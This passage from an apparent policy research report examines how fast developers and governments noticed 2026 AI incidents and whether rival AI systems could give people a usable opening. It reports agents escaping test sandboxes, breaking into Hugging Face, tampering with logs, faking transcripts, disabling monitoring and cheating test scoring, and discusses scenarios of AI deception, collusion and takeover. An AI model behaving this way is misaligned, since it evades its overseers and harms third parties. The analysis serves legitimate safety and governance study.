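In other ways, exercises probably make governments look faster than they are. The players are already in the room, have no other work and receive a clear briefing. Real officials may be asleep, travelling or busy with another problem. In 1973 and 2001, much of the delay came from finding people and passing on messages, which tabletop exercises largely leave out.

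It is less clear how much the choice of players matters. *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises* (Mandel, 1977) compared games played by professionals at RAND and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with student games at Yale, and found similar results. That would make large experiments much cheaper, since students are easier to recruit than senior officials. But the form of the game can change the outcome. In 1969 Hayward Alker and Ronald Brunner compared three simulations of the same crisis, which began with a nuclear explosion in the Soviet Union. The version with expert players ended in nuclear war between East and West. The other two, one of which ran entirely on a computer, did not come close to nuclear war.

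A realistic game also may not affect policy. Mandel mentions a series of Pentagon games in 1964 in which several senior officials took part. The games suggested that bombing North Vietnam would achieve little, but the United States began a sustained bombing campaign the next year.

### What an exercise would need to record

Organisers could make their exercises far more informative by keeping a log with times. Havron and Blanton (1977), in *Simulation for Crisis Management*, recommended testing selected parts of the American crisis system and measuring how well people took in, combined and passed on information, as well as how fast they did it. For a conflict between AI systems, the most useful records would be:

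- **Noticing:** when the first useful clue arrived, when a player first suggested the right explanation and when most of the group accepted it. Players could privately write down how likely they thought each explanation was, so that a confident chairman did not hide everyone else's doubts.
- **Options:** when someone first raised each option, and when and why the group dropped it.
- **Deciding:** when the group chose a course of action, whether it had the authority to do so and whether it later changed its mind.
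- **Carrying out:** how long it took to reach the companies, engineers or foreign officials whose help the plan needed. Some of these people should be outside the room and not waiting for the call.
- **The opening:** whether all this happened before the opportunity closed, at a time the players did not know in advance.

RAND's published scenario has no conflict between AI systems for people to exploit, so organisers would have to add one. They should also leave the cause for the players to discover. Groups that had not found it by the end of the session would then be right-censored, and researchers could still include them in a survival analysis.

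To learn how deadlines affect decisions, organisers would need to assign short and long deadlines at random to many groups. Suppose 30% of groups with plenty of time chose a dangerous option and 60% of hurried groups did. Even with a difference that large, researchers would need about 42 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. With 12 players in each group, that is about 1,000 people. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has already run hundreds of simulations of AI crises, so a study of that size looks feasible.

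## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026: how soon people knew and acted

In the best-documented cases where AI systems did something their developers had not intended, the developers took from nine days to at least six months to notice. Governments mostly learned of these incidents from the companies. The cases show how long it can take people to work out what has happened, which RAND's exercises could not show because the organisers told the players what had happened.

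### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction. They were not supposed to have internet access, but some reached it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except for the time of Hugging Face's announcement.

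- **About May 26:** An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a hacking test and advise that there is no need to stop it.
- **July 5:** After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software store. They shut it down, and the tests resume on July 7 with a rebuilt version.
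- **July 8:** Agents reach the internet again.
- **July 11, 4:38 a.m.:** Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's systems for the first time. The intrusion lasts until July 13.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose AI was responsible.
- **July 19, 12:03 p.m.:** A third alert reaches OpenAI. Staff begin stopping the tests at 5:37 p.m.
- **July 20:** The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI realises that its agents were probably involved.
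- **July 21:** OpenAI tells the public.

OpenAI's noticing time was therefore nine days from the start of the break-in. It was partly lucky, because what set off the third alert was an attack by agents on OpenAI's own computers. If they had stopped after leaving Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out. On July 17 it had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts that contact on July 16.)

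The warning lag was longer, as OpenAI stopped the tests 22 days after the June alert and almost eight weeks after its staff first saw the message board. The July 5 shutdown dealt with only one of the agents' routes out. Responders had identified the message board in June, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand its importance. OpenAI accepts that it could have acted sooner on some of these early signals.

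Hugging Face noticed faster, two to five days after the first theft of data. The intruders had moved through its systems over a weekend, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week". According to KQED, the company shut down the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

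To investigate the incident, Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Other organisations could avoid the initial delay by choosing and testing such a model before they need it.

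### From disclosure to a lawsuit

Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* dates their report to August 26, 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

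Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the intrusion by July 16, but nobody knew of OpenAI's role until July 20. California legislators held a hearing on August 10. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI on November 16, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The subpoena came 71 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the lawsuit came 118 days after it. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that a group of 15 states demanded OpenAI's records of the incident before the lawsuit.

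The break-in ended before officials knew what it was, so no government action could have changed its course. Bonta's lawsuit is meant to prevent another one by having a court order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

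The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If so, the public record covers at most about a third of the incidents OpenAI knew about.

### Incidents nobody was looking for

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23. Anthropic stopped all such tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

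These incidents therefore went unnoticed for about three months, but took only about a day to find once somebody looked. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on July 27. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

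In one of the incidents, Claude uploaded malicious software to a public registry. The registry's automatic security systems worked much faster than any of these reviews, removing the software after about an hour. By then, 15 real computers had downloaded and run it.

The next incidents were less serious but took almost as long to notice. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was practising tasks on randomly chosen websites, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic thus took 72 days to notice and another 9 to tell the police, who called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, though it was closer to three months. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*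 (2026) explains that the police had not noticed the tip because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports a similar case at the State Department. An Anthropic model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. On October 8 the company told the department, which had not processed any of them.

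On October 9, the day Anthropic described these incidents to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the group declared that reporting such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. The declaration came hours after the group heard the details and 83 days after the false tip. It did not explain how the government would enforce the demand.

Governments can also find problems themselves. Liu and Gold of CNN reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, in its own tests, caught an Anthropic model using fake identities to deceive real people.

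### A campaign run by people

In an earlier case, unlike the others, people directed the AI. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to attack about thirty organisations around the world, and later attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. Claude carried out most of the campaign, and people stepped in at a few important points. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on November 13, about two months after detection.

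Outsiders can't calculate how long it took to notice the campaign because its start date is hard to find. The authorities and at least some of the victims knew much earlier than the public, so the two months before publication don't measure how slow the response was.

The table separates the developer's noticing time from the time it took a government to learn of the incident.

| Incident | Developer notices | A government learns |
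|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems, July 11, 2026 | 9 days | By day 5 of the intrusion, by day 10 of OpenAI's role |
| Claude enters three organisations' systems, from April 2026 | 3–4 months for the earliest | At most 6 days after Anthropic |
| Claude enters a fourth organisation's systems, January 2026 | 6–8 months | By September 9, when Anthropic published |
| Claude files a visa application, May 2026 | 4–5 months | 4–5 months |
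| Claude sends the police a false tip, July 18, 2026 | 72 days | 81 days |
| Hackers use Claude for espionage, 2025 | Unknown | Within about 10 days of detection |

### What the legal deadlines cover

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. The details below come from the laws themselves and from the European Union's voluntary code of practice.

| Rule | Deadline | Clock starts when |
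|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The developer discovers a critical safety incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The company becomes aware of the serious incident |
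| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, including 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

The EU AI Act's reporting deadlines are maximums. A company must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident, even if that is on the second day.

All four deadlines run from when the company knows of an incident, so none limits how long it may take to notice one. If New York's 72-hour rule had applied to the false tip, the police would have heard after 75 days instead of 81. The rule would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI published the news a day after making the connection. Thailand's deadlines for reporting dangerous diseases also do little to speed up detection.

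Most of these incidents were also too minor for the laws to cover. At the August hearing, an official from California's emergency services office said the Hugging Face attack, carried out by 700 agents, "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The 15-day reporting deadline does not apply to incidents below that threshold, so the state can end up learning about them from a company's blog. The law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

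An earlier draft would have sent the reports directly to Attorney General Bonta's office, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. But a similar threshold would still have excluded this incident.

### The American and Chinese channel

In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents, according to the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. There is little public evidence that either government has used the channel. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

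A direct line can save hours, as the slow letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev showed. But it doesn't help officials notice an incident, and they may hesitate to tell a rival about one that exposes a weakness at home. The other side may also refuse the call, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart tried to reach him after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The new channel would be most useful if the two governments agreed in advance which incidents require a call and how soon, as health agencies have done for outbreaks.

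### Few cases, dated mostly by the companies

Nearly all of these few incidents come from two companies that chose to publish them. Other developers may have had fewer, or may not have looked for them. METR has documented dozens more across the major companies and wants those companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

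Most of the dates also come from the companies, which have an interest in looking prompt. The outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on July 7 to 13, so they checked the earlier alerts less closely. The agents had also corrupted some of the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) mentions attempts to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. The American military's first account of September 11 was wrong by many minutes even though nobody had altered the tapes.

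### Blindness or low stakes

These delays may have occurred because the companies could not see what their systems were doing. Anthropic did not know that its tests were connected to the internet until it searched the transcripts, and it searched them only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. OpenAI made the connection with the help of Hugging Face's evidence. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports a harsher view from Bonta, who calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable".

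People may instead have been slow to act because little was at stake. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the incidents in its October report as having had "minimal real-world impact". Even at Hugging Face, the agents accessed only five customer datasets. People acted quickly when they thought a problem was serious. OpenAI began stopping its tests five and a half hours after the July 19 alert, and Anthropic stopped its own on the first day of its review.

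Low stakes plausibly explain the four months before California's lawsuit, since there was no attack left to stop and prosecutors needed evidence. They don't explain well how long people took to notice incidents, because people cannot judge an event unimportant before they know about it. OpenAI's decision on June 27 fits both low perceived stakes and a failure to notice. Staff saw the activity and judged that it could continue, but they did not see what it would lead to, and two weeks later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

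Incidents may also become harder to notice. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If agents can do that reliably, the first sign of the next incident may again have to come from the victim.

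## Whether institutions could use a brief opening between rival AI systems

In most of the incidents of 2025 and 2026, people learned late what AI systems had been doing, and no AI system had an incentive to reveal it sooner. Rival systems might have that incentive, and they might also block or weaken one another. Several rivals could therefore leave people more chances to recover than a single dominant system would. Whether a government could use such a chance depends on how long it lasts and how fast officials can act.

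### Why several rivals might be safer than one

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose a thought experiment in which each superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is friendly. If 100 systems survive, about ten will probably be friendly and can act on people's behalf. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition of AI systems, as small states do by allying with larger ones.

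The calculation works only if the systems' values are fairly independent. If all 100 come from similar training methods, they may share the same flaw. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also points out that an AI aligned with its designers' aims may not stay that way if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that people could become casualties of a long war between AI systems, though they still tentatively prefer several systems to one.

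Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that competition could protect people even without an opening. If people can move from one superintelligence to another, a system that takes everything they have will drive them to its rivals and lose whatever they would have produced later, so it has a reason to take less. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave it, and the AI cares only about the short term. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a superintelligence would want what people produce. If machines could soon make the same things more cheaply, it would lose little by driving people away.

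Rivalry may also end too quickly to help anyone. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first powerful AI eliminates the second if:

attack time < lag time + defence time

Attack time is how long a system needs to prepare an attack, defence time is how long it needs to prepare a defence, and lag time is how far the second system is behind the first. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. If the second AI is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 25 and it survives. If it is 60 days behind, the attack comes 40 days before its defence is ready. If someone expects the lag to be months but attacks and defences to take days, the model's illustrative figures give at least a 92% chance that one system ends up dominant. The model assumes that the two systems cannot strike a bargain, so it may overstate how often rivalry ends in a decisive attack.

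### What an opening might look like

One system might disclose another's misconduct. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, an older model called Agent-3 helps expose its successor, Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its internal workings, as if Agent-4 had been sabotaging the work. Human researchers then write a memo about the finding, and a whistleblower gives it to a newspaper.

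The nearest real case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, whose staff used GLM 5.2, an open-source model, to analyse what OpenAI's agents had done, according to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). But people directed GLM 5.2, so the case doesn't show that an AI system would come forward by itself. The agents' behaviour gives some reason to doubt that one would. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that summarises the evidence, reports that three of about 1,200 agents considered warning people and none did. Another agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a quotation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. All of these agents came from one company and had no obvious reason to compete, so rivals might be more willing to inform on each other.

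If two systems reached a stalemate, tying up each other's computing power, people might regain control of networks that neither had the capacity left to defend. But a stalemate would be harder to see, and officials might learn of it only through side effects. Willison recounts a similar sign at OpenAI on July 4, when the activity of the company's agents overloaded an internal software store and caused an outage.

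A system might also ask people for support. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), another fictional scenario, Agent-4 contacts the leaders of several dozen countries and offers its help against the United States. Leaders would notice such an approach immediately, but they would then have to decide whether to believe it.

People could try to create an opening themselves. *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, an essay about a world with millions of AI assistants, describes an amnesty in which a company or government rewards any AI that admits to being misaligned. An AI that wanted paperclips, for example, might receive a million of them. Researchers could then question the AI, withdraw other copies of the same model and correct the training. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who contributed to the essay, worries more that people would break the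 deal than that an AI would reject it.

### How long it might last

Nobody has measured an opening between powerful AI systems, so any figure for how long one would last is an assumption. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a "takeoff" that could be fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) or slow (decades or centuries). Although these ranges describe takeoffs rather than openings, a fast takeoff would leave little time for an opening, because people would soon have nothing left to offer the systems or threaten them with.

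More recent authors mostly assume periods of weeks to years. *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* puts the whole period of conflict between human and AI factions at three or four years. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company is only two months ahead of its Chinese rival. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, less than three weeks pass between the leak of the memo about Agent-4 and the president's order to shut it down. Agent-4's campaign for other governments' support begins on November 5 and ends in a settlement in December.

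### The test

An opening that lasts for a time W is usable only if:

noticing time + decision time + implementation time < W

The first measure of response time starts when the opening begins, even if nobody knows about it yet. Suppose a rival AI publishes evidence against a dangerous system, and the opening lasts 72 hours. Officials take 20 hours to accept that the evidence is genuine and 30 hours to agree to disconnect a data centre, and engineers need 16 hours to do it. They finish in 66 hours, six hours before the opening closes. If the evidence first sits unread for a 48-hour weekend, they miss the opening by 42 hours, although they decide and act just as fast.

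The relevant figure is the share of past responses that took less time than W, because a few slow cases can distort the mean. The ten responses to financial panics took an average of about ten days from the first shock until a measure took effect, but seven took less than that and two took three days or less.

The table counts how many of the responses timed earlier would have fitted into openings of one hour, three days and three months.

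| Response | Clock runs from | Clock runs to | One hour | Three days | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause in the Flash Crash | Start of the large sale | Pause in trading | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Central banks and finance ministries | First shock | Measure takes effect | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cold War crisis groups | Attack, seizure, border closing or spy photograph | Course takes effect | 0 of 5 | 1 or 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
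| Evacuations at Chernobyl and Fukushima | Explosion or tsunami | Evacuation order | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| UN Security Council | Start of the crisis | First resolution | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| World Health Organization | First report or alert | Emergency declaration | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| AI developers, 2026 | Start of the incident | Developer notices | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

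Among the human responses, only the times for central banks, finance ministries and crisis groups run until something took effect, as the test requires. The times in the other rows stop earlier, so they make the institutions look faster than they were. The table leaves out surprise attacks because the record of them is mostly failures. The cases are few and mostly famous, so the shares are rough guides rather than probabilities.

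**One hour.** None of the 35 human responses fits. The automatic pause does, because engineers had made the decision in advance.

If the opening lasted three days, three or four of the 15 responses that ran until something took effect would have been in time. All came from leaders who already had the authority and the means to act. But the 2026 incidents suggest that people might not know about the opening. OpenAI took nine days to notice its agents' attack, the shortest time in the last row.

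All 15 responses would fit within a three-month opening, so deciding and acting would probably not be the main obstacle for a government that knew about it. Noticing the opening could still be the main obstacle, since three of the five AI incidents went unnoticed for more than three months. A plan that relied on a new peace operation would probably fail, because the regional organisations took almost four months or more on average to start one.

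### The Cuban Missile Crisis at ten times the pace

These comparisons assume that an AI conflict would unfold at the pace of past crises. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a faster pace in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), asking what would have happened if a century of technological and political change had taken ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. At that rate, the five days he took to settle on a blockade would have been about 12 hours.

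MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about an uneven acceleration, in which technology moves ten times faster while people think, meet and learn at their usual speed. They compare this to living through the past century's changes while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If everything sped up tenfold, including people, the outcome would be the same as with no acceleration.

In the usability test, an uneven acceleration divides W by ten. An opening of three months becomes nine days, and 10 of the 15 responses fit instead of all 15. An opening of three days becomes about seven hours, and only the Federal Reserve's statement on September 11, 2001, fits. An opening of an hour becomes six minutes, which is too short for any of the responses.

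Some evidence supports this kind of acceleration. In the Flash Crash, trading programs moved prices within milliseconds, while regulators took 35 days to approve a rule. In July 2026, according to Greenblatt, OpenAI's agents found within four hours a way to cheat on every task in their hacking test.

But the agents then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats. AI systems also have to wait for things outside their control. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, but they speed up research only about 50 times overall, because the company lacks the computing power to run enough experiments. A conflict over data centres, chip factories or weapons would also face physical limits, and a system that wanted a government's support would have to wait for an answer. AI advisers might also help officials decide faster, although they would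 be less help to engineers who have to reach a building and disconnect it. A tenfold acceleration is therefore a useful stress test, but it would be a mistake to apply it to every stage of a conflict.

### The case that institutions are too slow

In *The Politics of Speed*, published by United Nations University in April 2026, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that two rival military AI systems could start a "flash war" before a diplomat could pick up the phone. Military decisions that once took people hours now take algorithms seconds or less. In Marwala's example, one AI estimates a 70% chance that an enemy will attack and takes up a defensive position. The enemy's AI treats that position as a sign of an imminent attack and responds, which seems to confirm the first estimate. Diplomacy, law and democratic oversight are slow by design, because they exist to weigh consequences and build legitimacy.

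The record of 2026 strengthens the argument because it suggests people may not even notice an opening in time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that experts disagree on whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control. Such an AI would have good reasons to deceive its designers.

This case is convincing for openings that last minutes or hours but weaker for longer ones, because a battle that starts in seconds may take months to decide. Computers trade in milliseconds, but the Bank of England still had five days to respond to Britain's bond crisis. Marwala also recommends slowing some systems down, for example by requiring a person's approval before they act. If rival AI systems could not evade such rules, their conflict might move more slowly and people might have more time.

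### The case for a few people with authority

Individual officials can act faster than their institutions do on average. On September 11, 2001, for example, officials ordered American air traffic grounded without a vote, within about 40 minutes of the second crash.

In 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It badly disrupted Britain's National Health Service. By that evening, an independent researcher had stopped it from spreading by buying a domain name, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). Some hospital organisations had already shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough.

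People who hold this view can add that openings may last weeks or years, as most of the recent authors assume. If so, a small group with the right powers would have enough time even after a slow start.

The fastest actions were fairly simple. Buying a domain name required nobody's permission and harmed nobody, and aircraft can land and take off again the next day. Disconnecting a large data centre would be a much bigger risk for a government, which would perhaps be acting on the word of an AI it had no reason to trust. The longer durations are also scenario writers' guesses. Kokotajlo says the AI Futures Project's story feels "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic" to him, though he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the exercises his group runs.

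A fast response may not be enough, either. In that scenario, the president orders Agent-4 shut down within three weeks of the leak, which is quick by historical standards. But Chinese hackers have already stolen a copy with Agent-4's secret help, and Agent-4 soon copies itself to other computers around the world. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an oversight committee hears the evidence against Agent-4 in time to stop using it, but votes 6–4 to continue because members fear losing their lead over China.

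### Rivals that hide, fake or prolong an opening

Human history may be a poor guide because AI rivals could control what people see. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the government asks Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, to test each other, but Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs. It also draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour, and human scientists find the results ambiguous. Agent-4 and the leading Chinese AI seem to be on opposite sides of a contest between two countries but have secretly joined forces, so an official who tried to play one off against the other would be relying on a rivalry that didn't exist.

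A system could also prolong an opening because it benefited from it. *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* compares this to the European colonisation of America. A native leader who was losing a civil war would offer the British a foothold in return for military aid, and the other side would then turn to the French. Everyone could see where this was leading, but they could not coordinate well enough to stop it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, more than a dozen countries refuse American inspections and start using Agent-4. The opening then closes because the three AI systems agree to divide up outer space, and only the White House hears about the deal.

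This is a good reason not to treat the shares in the table as forecasts. Surprise attacks, in which the enemy hid its plans, are a better comparison than most of the table's cases, and several of the governments attacked took days or months to act on good warnings.

The test still helps because deception affects its parts predictably. Hiding an opening lengthens noticing time. Faking one lengthens decision time because officials have to check the evidence, and if they skip the check, they may help the more dangerous system. Prolonging an opening increases W, but the extra time may be worth little if people grow more dependent on an AI during it. A careful government would therefore also ask whether it would be stronger or weaker when the opening closed.

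### The political window after an AI crisis

A conflict between AI systems could also create a political opportunity. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding international rules on AI almost impossible now. A severe AI crisis might change that by making delay more harmful and temporarily weakening those who could block an agreement. Chernobyl, for example, led to binding agreements on nuclear safety that the Cold War had prevented.

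This window would open once governments knew about the crisis, so how quickly they noticed it would matter much less. It would probably last longer than an opening between AI systems, but it would still be brief. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that such windows close when attention shifts, old interests reassert themselves or another crisis begins. They recommend drafting treaties in advance and deciding which events would give officials emergency powers.

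A window might not open if the harm fell unevenly. Wilkinson and colleagues think the 2008 financial crisis led to extensive reforms partly because every major economy was in trouble at once. WannaCry spread around the world but led to few international rules, because no institution had the authority to make them. If an American AI system crippled a Chinese one, China might want a treaty immediately, while the United States might want to keep its advantage.
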